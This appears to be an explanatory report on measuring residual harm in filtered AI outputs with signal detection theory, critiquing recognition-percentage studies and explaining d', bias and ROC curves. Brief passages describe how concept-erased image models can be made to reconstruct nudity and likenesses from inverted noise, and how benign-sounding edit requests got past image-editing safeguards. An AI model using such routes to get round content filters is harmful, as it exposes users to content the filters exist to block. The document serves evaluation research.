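# Measuring residual harm in filtered AI outputs with signal detection methods

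## What is residual harm in a filtered AI output, and how is it measured now?

Residual harm is harmful content, or the effect of such content, that remains in an AI system's output after filtering. A filter, in the broad sense, is any step that removes, hides, blurs, replaces or rewrites harmful content before a person receives the output. Companies filter the outputs of image generators and chatbots because the models can produce nudity, gore, the likeness of a real politician or a copyrighted character, sometimes when the user didn't mean to ask for it. Filters miss some harmful content, so someone has to check the filtered outputs, usually by showing some of them to a few people and asking what they recognise.

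Signal detection theory is a set of methods, mostly from psychology, for analysing judgments in which a person has to decide on uncertain evidence whether something is there. It separates what the person can perceive from how ready they are to say yes. The related field of psychophysics studies how perception changes with the strength of a physical stimulus. For a filter, that means how recognition falls as the blur or edit gets heavier. Most human checks of filters use neither approach and instead report a recognition percentage, which is the share of judgments in which raters say they recognise the harmful content in filtered outputs.

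### What a filter does to an output

The bluntest filters block an output before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes a last step in which a safety-trained model inspects the finished image and decides whether it violates policy, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety system built on the same foundations. Chatbots can use the same kind of filter. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a moderation classifier checked every reply before it reached a participant's browser. If the classifier flagged a reply, the system suppressed it and generated new ones until one passed. Participants also had a button for reporting bad content, and none of them reported any. The lack of reports is very weak evidence about residual harm, since participants may not have noticed bad content or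 may not have bothered to report it.

Blocking withholds the whole output from the user. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, argue that someone who comes across unacceptable content by accident is better served by a system that replaces the unacceptable part and keeps the rest. There are many ways to do that. *Imago Obscura* (2025), a privacy tool for photographs, offers blurring and pixelation, which leave the content in place at lower detail, and inpainting, where a generative model removes the content and fills the gap with generated material. *SafeEditor* (2025) edits a finished image in rounds and in one case turns a nude figure into a clothed portrait. Text can similarly be rewritten to remove a slur or a dangerous step while keeping the rest of the reply.

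The system that Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose in *REVISION* also replaces unacceptable content. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text) looks for such content in the finished picture, draws a box around it and writes a description of a safe substitute. An editing model then changes only what is inside the box. For example, the system replaces Iron Man with a generic robot and Donald Trump with a "politician".

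Concept erasure alters the image generator so that it stops producing certain content, such as nudity. Although this changes the model rather than its output, researchers check the results the same way they check edited images, by showing them to people. Much of the evidence on human checks comes from erasure studies.

Delivered outputs still need checking after a concept has been erased from the generator, because the model can often still produce it. Das and colleagues tested three well-known erasure techniques on nudity, two copyrighted characters and six public figures. They generated 50 images per concept with an unmodified model, turned each image into the noise from which a diffusion model could rebuild it, and gave that noise to the erased models with an empty prompt. The erased models reconstructed the unacceptable images, although the same techniques had appeared effective when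 users could only type text.

Checks on the request can also miss harm. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four image-editing systems with harmless-sounding edits to unsafe pictures. Even the two stricter systems, from Google and OpenAI, allowed more than 75% of these edits. The output can therefore be harmful even when the request looks harmless or the model has been treated.

### Presence, perception and harm

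"Is the harmful content still in there?" can mean several different things, and studies slide between them.

Residual harm can mean that the content is still physically present in the filtered output. A lightly blurred face, for example, may carry enough information for software to identify it even when no human viewer can. The opposite case, where the content may never have been there, is at least as awkward for a study. Singh and colleagues label each test image by the prompt that produced it, and say these labels are "intended rather than verified". When they checked their male-nudity images by hand, many showed a man who was dressed or only partly undressed. A rater who sees no nudity in the filtered version of such an image is right, but the filter gets credit for removing nudity that was never there.

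Or it can mean that a person perceives the content. This depends on the viewer as well as the image. Someone who has never heard of a cartoon character will not recognise it at any level of blur.

Whether the output does harm is a separate question, and partly one of policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, let the model's operator define "risky content", and they note that a standard nudity detector includes categories, such as feet, that many people would not call sexual. A viewer can recognise something in a filtered picture without anyone being harmed. Conversely, a text answer could be reworded politely and still contain the same dangerous instructions.

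Human checks measure perception. Their authors, and even more their readers, tend to treat the result as a measure of harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A woman keeps her phone in her coat pocket, set to vibrate, and sometimes reaches for it because she thinks it buzzed. If it did buzz, that is a hit. If it buzzed and she didn't reach for it, that is a miss. Reaching for it when it didn't buzz is a false alarm, and leaving it alone when it didn't buzz is a correct rejection. If she catches nearly every call, she may have a fine sense of touch, or she may just check her pocket every ten seconds. To tell which, we also need to know how often she reaches for the phone when it hasn't buzzed.

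Moments when the phone buzzes are signal trials, and quiet moments are noise trials. With filtered outputs, a signal trial uses an output whose source contained the harmful content, and a noise trial uses a matched output whose source did not.

| | Rater says the content is there | Rater says it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal trial** (source contained the content) | Hit | Miss |
| **Noise trial** (matched source did not) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

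The source of an image determines its trial's row in the table, regardless of what the filter leaves visible. If a filter removes a gun from a picture without a trace, the picture still counts as a signal trial, and a rater who answers "no gun" scores a miss despite being right about what is visible. The builder of a filter aims for misses. When every image comes from a harmful source, the recognition percentage is the hit rate, and the bottom row of the table is empty.

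### A recognition study in full

The human study in *REVISION* is a good example because it is described in enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues drew 36 images from a set of 800 they had generated. Of the 36, 26 showed a single unacceptable item and 10 showed several people or objects. Eighteen were originals and 18 had been through the filter. No image appeared in both versions, so memory of an original could not influence anyone's answer about the edited version.

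The raters were 35 volunteers, all second-year computer science undergraduates with no other part in the research. They worked in a lab, on a web interface that showed the images in random order. For each image, they said whether it contained material from each of five categories: copyrighted characters, drugs or alcohol, weapons or violence, public figures, and nudity or sexualised content. They could answer Yes, No or Unsure, and anyone who answered Yes also typed one to three words to name what they saw. The researchers counted an image as recognised when the rater chose Yes for the category the image's prompt had called for, and counted Unsure as not recognised.

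Thirty-five raters each judged 18 images per condition, giving 630 judgments per condition. For the original images, raters recognized the character or person in 602 judgments, or 95.56% (the paper's results table prints 95.99, which does not match its own count). Most of the other 28 were Unsure answers from raters who did not know the character or person shown. For the filtered images, raters reported recognition in 97 judgments, or 15.40%, but many of these came with only a vague name such as "superhero" or "TV character". After the researchers excluded the vague names, 64 judgments remained, or 10.16%. The abstract reports the result as a fall from 96% to 10%.

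A drop of eighty points is hard to explain unless the filter removed a lot of harm. How much harm remains is much less certain, and the estimate depends on several choices.

The paper counts Unsure answers as non-detections and calls this conservative. That is fair for the original images, where it lowers the starting figure, but for the filtered images it makes the filter look more effective, because a rater who half-recognises a celebrity and picks Unsure adds nothing to the residual. The paper does not report the number of Unsure answers for filtered images, so readers cannot recalculate the residual with those answers counted as detections.

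The 15.40% and 10.16% figures measure different things. The 10.16% measures whether the protected identity survives, which makes it the better figure for copyright. There, the answer "superhero" is arguably a success, since the viewer saw a costume and could not say whose. The 15.40% is closer to measuring whether anything in the category survives, which is what matters for nudity or weapons, because a generic word like "gun" already identifies the harm. The paper gives no figure for the originals with generic answers excluded, so the 10.16% has no like-for-like baseline. The before and after figures also come from different pictures, because no picture appeared in both versions. With eighteen images on each side, a few easy or hard ones could shift either figure noticeably.

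The largest gap is that the paper reports no false-alarm rate. It could hardly have measured one from filtered benign images, because the researchers had prompted for at least one unacceptable item in all 800 images. Someone looking at an edited picture of a muscular robot may well type "superhero" whether or not the original included Iron Man. The recognition percentage doesn't separate such guesses from real recognition, so most of the 97 judgments could be guesses, or hardly any.

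### How common the recognition percentage is

Other recent studies use much the same method, sometimes on a far larger scale. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), a November paper on concept erasure, five students labelled images as nude or not nude, 2,000 for each of eleven versions of a model. They labelled 50.85% of the untreated model's images as nude. After erasure, the figure was between 1.15% and 19.25%, depending on the method. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used the same design two months earlier with a different generator, and its annotators labelled 1,800 of 2,000 images from the untreated model as nude.

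All the images in both studies came from prompts chosen to elicit nudity, yet annotators in the first study judged about half of the untreated images not to be nude. Part of any low figure after erasure therefore reflects images that would have been harmless anyway. A residual of 10% is a much bigger achievement against a baseline of 90% than against one of 51%, so comparing only the final percentages across papers is misleading.

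*SPEED* (2025) asked raters whether the filtered content was gone, rather than whether it was present. Thirty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, voted yes or no on images from models that were supposed to no longer generate Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. The average yes rate was 98.47% for the paper's own method and 98.76% for a rival called RECE, which correspond to recognition rates of 1.53% and 1.24%. A worker inclined to answer yes would improve the filter's score here but worsen it in the nudity studies. Both scores are also too close to 100% to separate the two methods, even though their results are visibly different. According to the paper, RECE sometimes replaces Mickey with a generic human figure.

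The rule for handling doubtful answers matters here too. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), on unlearning in vision-language models, had three annotators sort 175 outputs into safe and unsafe, and they agreed unanimously on only 63% of them. The researchers then tried three rules for settling disagreements and borderline cases. The choice of rule shifted the share of successful attacks by about five percentage points, both before and after unlearning, but the drop from unlearning stayed at roughly 36 points under all three. A five-point shift is small compared with that drop, but it is much larger than the gap between *SPEED* and its rival and about as large as the change from 15.40% to 10.16% in *REVISION*.

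### Severity scores

Some researchers rate how severe the harmful content in an image is, rather than whether it is present. Zhang and colleagues built a filter called AHV-D&S that works inside a diffusion transformer, a common type of image generator, while the image is forming. It finds the prompt words that steer the image towards risky content and weakens their influence. Three annotators rated the images from 100 sexual prompts on a five-point scale, where 1 meant no sexual content, 2 mildly suggestive content, 3 partial nudity or noticeable sexual implication, 4 clear nudity or strong sexual content, and 5 explicit sexual content. The average rating was 3.70 for the unfiltered model, 2.84 for a rival method and 2.39 for AHV-D&S.

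The scale measures partial improvement that a yes-or-no answer would miss, such as when an explicit image becomes mildly suggestive. On these figures, the filter lowered the score by just under half the distance from its starting point to 1. The annotators also agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.888, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The mean severity score hides how harm is distributed across the images. A mean of 2.39 could describe a hundred slightly suggestive pictures, or a majority of clean ones and a few dozen that are still explicit, and an operator would feel very differently about the two. The standard deviation rose from 1.19 before filtering to 1.37 after, which hints at the second case. A severity score also combines perception and harm in a single number, since the rater must first make out what is in the picture and then decide how much it matters. Like the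 recognition percentage, it needs noise trials. The annotators rated images from 100 benign prompts for quality and faithfulness but not for sexual content, so we don't know what severity score they would have given an innocent picture.

Other papers use similar scales. *Mosaic* (2026) showed 13 participants the original image and the name of the target, and had them rate from 1 to 5 how well a method had removed the target. *ScaleErasure* (2026) had ten evaluators use a 1-to-5 scale to score the removal of several kinds of content, and added the scores up to a total out of 1,000. In *Mosaic* especially, the participants knew exactly what to look for, unlike a user who receives only the filtered image.

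Research on a related problem, detecting AI-edited images, already reports false alarms. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged whether single images were real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 63.8% of one set of edited images. They also called 28.4% of the untouched images edited, a false-alarm rate the researchers could measure because they had included real images.

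## What does a recognition percentage leave out?

A recognition percentage leaves out the false-alarm rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake." Wixted's example is a memory test that shows people only faces they have already studied, so anyone who always says yes scores 100%. With filtered images, the opposite bias can also mislead, since a rater who always says no gives the filter a perfect score no matter how much of the content is still visible.

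Signal detection theory supplies what a recognition percentage leaves out by putting the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) into a simple model of how a rater decides. The model gives one number for sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), and another for the rater's readiness to say yes, the criterion c.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

Suppose raters look at edited street scenes and say whether someone is holding a gun. Before the edit, someone held a gun in half of the scenes and an umbrella or a phone in the other half. The filter edited all the scenes in the same way. Each picture gives the rater some evidence for a gun, such as the angle of an arm or a dark smear near a hand. The signal detection model treats all of this evidence as a single quantity, which is higher when the scene looks more like it contains a gun and which only the rater has access to.

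The evidence varies even among noise trials, because some umbrellas look rather like rifles and because attention and the nervous system fluctuate. In the basic model, the evidence on noise trials follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The evidence on signal trials follows a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards if anything of the gun survives. If nothing survives, the two curves coincide. If the curves overlap, the rater can't avoid errors and can only pick a cut-off, saying yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. H is the share of the signal curve above the cut-off, and F is the share of the noise curve above it.

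Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the noise curve has a mean of 0, the signal curve has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, the hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%. If the rater becomes more cautious and moves the cut-off to 1.5, the hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. The recognition percentage has dropped by 24 points even though the pictures have not changed.

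A researcher has to work backward from the observed rates to the curves, using a function called z. It converts the share of values below a point into that point's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. In any normal distribution, about 84% of values lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. Half lie below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Likewise, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Excel computes z with NORM.S.INV.

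Now take a rater who false-alarms on 16% of noise trials. Only the top 16% of the noise curve clears the cut-off, so the mean of that curve must lie one standard deviation below it, which is z(0.16). In general, the noise mean lies z(F) away from the cut-off and the signal mean lies z(H) away, with negative values meaning below. The distance between the two means is therefore

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell signal from noise, and larger values mean that they can do so more reliably. The midpoint between the two means lies ½[z(H) + z(F)] from the cut-off, and c is the same distance with the sign reversed:

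c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A rater says yes sparingly when c is positive and freely when c is negative. Because z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, researchers adjust such rates slightly before using either formula.

Calculating d′ and c requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, a hit rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 28.4% give a d′ of about 0.92 and a c of about 0.11. Participants had some ability to tell altered images from untouched ones, though not much, and they leaned very slightly towards calling an image untouched.

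Percent correct and hit rate minus false-alarm rate are simpler to calculate than d′, but bias affects both. Wixted compares a participant who says yes to 84% of old faces and 16% of new ones with another who says yes to 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but their bias, c, is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, a common informal correction, gives 68 points for the first and 48 for the second. If the two had been rating a filter, their recognition percentages would have been 84% and 98%.

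Pooling different people's answers can also understate their sensitivity. If these two participants contribute equally to a pooled hit rate of 91% and a pooled false-alarm rate of 33%, the resulting d′ is 1.78, which is lower than either person's own. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with comparable sensitivity and bias.

### The 15.40% recalculated

Singh and colleagues report 15.40% recognition for filtered images, so H = 0.154, but F is unknown. The table below uses four hypothetical values of F to show how much depends on it.

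| Supposed F | d′ | c | Predicted correct in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 57% |
| 0.154 | 0 | 1.02 | 50% |

The last column converts d′ into a predicted score on a task that is easier to picture. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), a rater sees two filtered images, one from a harmful source and one from a benign source, and picks the one from the harmful source. Guessing gives 50%. Under the model, the expected score is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a share. The √2 appears because the rater compares two variable quantities, whose difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one.

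Raters could give the same 97 yes answers out of 630 whether F is 0.02 or 0.154. If F is 0.02, the filter leaks. Raters rarely say yes, but what they see would let them pick out the harmful source about three times in four. Their d′ of 1.03 is slightly higher than the 0.92 from the study of AI-edited images, where the hit rate was more than four times as high. If F is 0.154, raters say yes just as often when the source was innocent, so their sensitivity under the model is zero. The filter has then done as well as a test of human perception can show.

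The row closest to the truth probably depends on the category. F may be very low for nudity, because few people would report nudity in a picture of someone fully dressed. It may be higher for public figures and copyrighted characters, because the filter replaces them with something of the same kind. A single F for all five categories would hide these differences, as a single H does.

The raw answers may already contain part of what is missing. Raters judged every image on all five categories, so a filtered picture whose source contained only a weapon can serve as a noise trial for nudity or for public figures. Singh and colleagues don't report those answers. A d′ calculated from them would at least rest on data, but it would probably be too high. A street scene with a rifle edited out gives raters little reason to think of a superhero, so these trials would probably understate F.

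The stricter count, which drops vague answers such as "superhero", lowers the recognition percentage by a third, to 10.16%, but sensitivity could still be higher. Dropping those answers would cut false alarms as well as hits, possibly by a larger proportion, since few people would type "Iron Man" when shown a robot that wasn't derived from Iron Man. If the false-alarm rate F fell from 5% to 1% under the stricter rule, d′ would rise from 0.63 to 1.05.

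The change in d′ between unfiltered and filtered images can be estimated without knowing the false-alarm rate F, provided F was the same for both. Raters recognised 95.56% of the originals and 15.4% of the filtered images. If F was equal, it cancels out of the subtraction, and d′ fell by z(0.9556) − z(0.154), or about 2.7, which would be a very large effect. The assumption is shaky, because an edited benign picture may look odd enough to cause more false alarms than an untouched one, or vague enough to cause fewer.

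Singh and colleagues recognise the underlying problem when they discuss software detectors. They tested three vision-language models on unfiltered images, and the share of nudity images flagged ranged from 59.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 98.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They warn against ranking the models by this score, because a model can raise it by over-flagging and it doesn't separate correct detections from false positives. The same objection applies to the students' yes answers.

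### The ROC curve and confidence ratings

A hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (F) describe a rater at one cut-off. As the cut-off moves from very strict to very lenient, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a rater who can't tell signal from noise, the curve is the diagonal where H equals F. The greater the rater's sensitivity, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where every answer is right. A rater whose bias changes stays on the same curve unless their sensitivity changes too.

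The area under the curve summarises it in one number, from 0.5 for the diagonal to 1 for perfect performance. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit David Green with proving in 1964 that this area equals the share of correct answers an unbiased observer would give in a 2AFC task. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen signal trial yields more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial, which is also the chance that such an observer chooses correctly. The result holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. The percentages in the last column of the table above are therefore also the areas under the four ROC curves that the model implies.

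Wixted traces these ideas to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement of a stimulus, so a person's errors carry information about how well they can tell two stimuli apart. Engineers studying radar did much of the early work on detection after the Second World War, which explains the word "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic". Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the approach to the psychology of vision in 1954, and Green and Swets set it out in full in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

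Medicine had a problem much like that of filter testing. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland reported that his colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because some radiologists were more ready than others to report disease. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, a 1988 article in *Science*, Swets argued for the ROC as the standard measure for any system that sorts cases into two classes, from medical imaging to weather forecasting and lie detection. Unlike other measures of accuracy, the ROC does not change with the operator's bias or with how common the condition is. A human check of a filter is also a diagnostic system, with raters as the instrument.

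Collecting a whole curve sounds laborious, but it doesn't require running the study several times with different instructions. Raters can say how sure they are, and each level of confidence then serves as a cut-off. A scale with four levels gives three points on the curve. Here is an invented example, in which raters judge 100 filtered images from harmful sources and 100 from benign ones:

| What counts as a yes | H | F | d′ |
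|---|---|---|---|
| Only "certainly there" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| "Certainly" or "probably there" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Anything except "certainly not there" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

A study that reported only a recognition percentage could have published 10%, 25% or 50% from these same answers, depending on how it worded the question. The ratings also show d′ falling steadily as the cut-off becomes more lenient, which a yes-or-no task would hide. Under the basic model, d′ should be the same in every row.

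Some psychologists reject the model's starting point and argue that evidence can be all or nothing. On their view, a rater either detects the content or doesn't, and some of those who don't will guess yes. This is plausible for a famous face or a logo, which a viewer may either recognise or not. Theories of this kind usually predict ROCs made of straight lines, and the simplest estimates true detection as (H − F)/(1 − F). For Singh and colleagues' filter, that gives 14%, 11%, 6% and 0% for the four supposed values of F. The choice of theory therefore changes the units, but the answer still depends on F, which nobody measured. Graded confidence is hard to explain on a strict all-or-nothing view, and a curved ROC would count against it, but testing this requires ratings of actual filtered images.

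### When one distribution is wider than the other

The falling d′ in the invented example comes from a difference in spread between the signal and noise distributions. If both are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) instead of H against F turns the ROC curve into a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution, so equal standard deviations give a slope of 1. A line fitted to the three invented points has a slope of about 0.84, which means the standard deviation of the evidence is about 1.2 times as large on signal trials as on noise trials.

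Filters could easily produce this unequal spread. A filter that edits most pictures cleanly but barely touches a few produces signal trials that range from nothing visible to everything visible. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect" for some yes-or-no tasks, and note that yes-or-no data can't test it. When the assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion, although it is supposed to be independent of it.

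The usual replacement is d_a. It divides the distance between the two means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, a kind of average width. With s for the slope of the line, it can be calculated from any point on it:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s is 1, d_a equals d′. The area under the fitted curve, written A_z, equals Φ(d_a/√2). In the invented example, d_a is about 0.46 and A_z is about 0.63. Joining the three points and the corners of the plot with straight lines would give a slightly smaller area, about 0.62, because the lines run below the curve.

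Spread could matter a good deal for the 15.40%. If we guess that F was 0.10 and the slope was 0.8, d_a is almost exactly 0, whereas the basic model gave a d′ of 0.26. On the same assumptions, raters strict enough to false-alarm on only 2% of benign images would still say yes to about 5% of the harmful ones, so a d_a near 0 doesn't show that the filter is perfect. An index based on averages can miss a small group of pictures that the filter failed to clean, and those are the pictures an operator most wants to know about. They show up at the far left of the ROC curve, where only the most confident answers count. A real mixture of clean and untouched pictures also wouldn't follow a normal distribution, so for this purpose the left end of the plotted curve is more useful than any single index.

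### Why A′ is not assumption-free

Researchers who distrust the normal curves often turn to A′ ("A-prime"), which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate. Irwin Pollack and Donald Norman proposed it in 1964, reasoning from geometry. A rater at one known point on the plot could reach any point on the straight lines from there to the bottom left and top right corners just by answering some trials at random. The true curve can't lie below those lines, and a similar argument rules out a region towards the top left. Two triangles remain in doubt, and A′ counts half of their area. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

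A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A′ is derived without reference to a distribution, and it is popular largely for that reason. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited the papers behind A′ and a related measure of bias, and looked closely at 40. Twenty-eight of these used the measures on data, and 25 of the 28 justified the choice by saying that the measures were nonparametric or made no assumptions about distributions. Son and Bolton (2025) still call A′ "nonparametric" in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, where they use it to score the explanations that accompany film recommendations.

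Macmillan and Creelman show that the assumptions are there all the same. Any formula that turns one pair of rates into a sensitivity score also fixes which other pairs get the same score, and these trace out an ROC curve. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, had derived the implied curves for a dozen or so common indices. For A′, Macmillan and Creelman rewrite the formula as

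A′ = ½ + ½ × p × (1 − 1/a²)

where p is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, and a² is the odds of a yes on signal trials divided by the odds of a yes on noise trials. When sensitivity is low, the second factor dominates, and A′ behaves much as if the evidence followed logistic distributions, which look similar to normal ones. When sensitivity is high, a² is so large that the factor is nearly 1, and p does the work. That corresponds to rectangular distributions, in which evidence is equally likely anywhere within a range and never falls outside it. Macmillan and Creelman say that ROC data don't support such distributions. A pitcher can develop a curve ball without knowing any aerodynamics, they remark, and the ball still obeys physics.

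In practice, A′ can change with bias even when sensitivity does not. If the basic model is right and d′ stays at 2, A′ is 0.91 for a rater with no bias and 0.86 for one whose c is −1, while the true area is 0.92 for both. The discrepancy is smaller at the low rates in the filter study. With F at 0.02, A′ would be 0.75 against a model area of 0.77, and with F at 0.10 it would be 0.60 against 0.57. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about F. However, Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1993 suggestion by Wayne Donaldson that A′ may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the distributions are normal but unequal in width.

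Macmillan and Creelman recommend A_z instead, following Swets, who found that indices from detection theory best fitted the available data across a wide range of disciplines. A_z takes more effort because it can't be calculated from a single pair of rates, but in a filter study that already includes benign images, the extra work is mostly asking raters how sure they are.

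## Can a shift in response bias look like a working filter?

A shift in response bias can look like a working filter, and the effect can be large. When raters become more reluctant to say yes, the recognition percentage falls just as it would if the filter had removed some of the harmful content. Raters also sometimes become more willing to say yes, which makes a good filter look ineffective.

### What moves a rater's cut-off

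The simplest cause of a shift in response bias is the wording of the raters' instructions. Raters asked to report any trace of nudity will say yes more often than raters asked to report only nudity they are sure of.

The consequences of errors matter too. A moderator has reason to flag doubtful images if their manager complains about every missed one, and to let them through if the manager complains about blocked holiday photos. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

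Fatigue is harder to classify. Tired raters may say no by default, which looks like caution, or they may stop looking properly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Lapses like these change d′ as well as c. If an unbiased rater with a d′ of 1.5 starts saying no without looking on one trial in five, the hit rate falls from 77% to 62% and the false-alarm rate from 23% to 18%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 1.21 and a c of 0.30. If raters saw the filtered images last, some of the effect of their fatigue would look like an effect of the filter, even in a study that calculated d′.

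The cause that psychologists have studied most is prevalence, meaning how common the content is among the items a rater sees.

### The criterion an ideal rater would choose

A rater who expects little harmful content should demand more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory gives the exact amount, using a second measure of the cut-off called β ("beta"). β is the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the noise curve there, which is how many times more likely that much evidence is on a signal trial than on a noise trial.

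Saying yes rather than no gains something if the content is there, because the rater scores a hit and avoids a miss. It loses something if the content is absent, because the rater gives up a correct rejection and makes a false alarm. The rater should say yes whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which puts the best cut-off at

β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

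In the basic model, c = ln(β) / d′. The table below applies the rule to a rater with a constant d′ of 1.5 and equal payoffs, so only prevalence changes.

| Share of items that are harmful | Best β | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.92 | 43% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.46 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% |

The hit rate falls from 77% in the top row to about 11% in the bottom row, though the harmful items are no harder to detect. At 5% prevalence, 50 of 1,000 items are harmful, and the ideal rater catches about six of them and wrongly flags about three harmless ones. That rater is right 95.2% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who always says no.

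Equal payoffs don't describe safety work well. If correct answers earn no reward and a miss is penalized 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best β at 5% prevalence returns to 1 and the hit rate to 77%. But a volunteer rating pictures in a lab has no particular reason to weigh errors as the operator does unless someone explains that weighting.

Suppose a company tests its unfiltered outputs on a set in which half the sources are harmful, then audits filtered outputs from everyday traffic, where one source in twenty is harmful. Even if the filter did nothing, ideal raters' recognition percentage would fall by 66 points. Singh and colleagues avoided this version of the problem in their study of the *REVISION* filter by mixing original and filtered images in one random order, although their raters could still have been more cautious about images that looked edited.

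A strong filter can also make harmful images rare. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, the share of images that students called nude ranged from about half to about 1%, depending on the version of the model. Someone who labels such images one model at a time will see nudity often in some batches and hardly ever in others. Their criterion could then shift with the strength of the filter, and the percentages would reflect both the filter's effect on the images and the shift in criterion.

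### People miss rare targets

People do shift in the direction the rule predicts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had participants search displays somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

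In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment in which people looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. They reported false alarms as well as misses, so we can calculate d′ and c from the averages for the ten people who did the standard version of the task.

| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
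|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

The misses tripled while d′ stayed the same. Each false-alarm rate comes from only a few errors, so the match in d′ is partly luck, but it shows that a change in bias alone can account for a change in hits. Between the first and last rows, the participants raised c by 0.78, while an ideal searcher with equal payoffs would have raised it by about 1.04.

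Fleck and Mitroff doubt that the misses were failures to see the target. Ten other participants did the same task but could press a key to correct their previous answer. They missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets before corrections, much like the first group, and 4%, 10% and 10% after. The remaining rise was not statistically significant. Many participants had apparently noticed the tool just after pressing "no". The effect would then be more of a worry for crowdworkers clicking through thousands of pictures than for raters who take their time over each one.

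Hasty key presses probably don't explain all of the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each setting a low prevalence of 1–30% against a medium one of 40–60%. Low prevalence made people more conservative by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is consistent with no change. The true criterion shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

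Experts, too, can miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared mammography specialists' performance on the same cancers in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press account of the study, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common. There are exceptions, such as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no rise in misses for rare lesions even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

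*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports two experiments in which people missed threatening targets more often when they were rarer, just as they did neutral ones. This gives little support to the idea that harmful content will catch the eye however rare it is.

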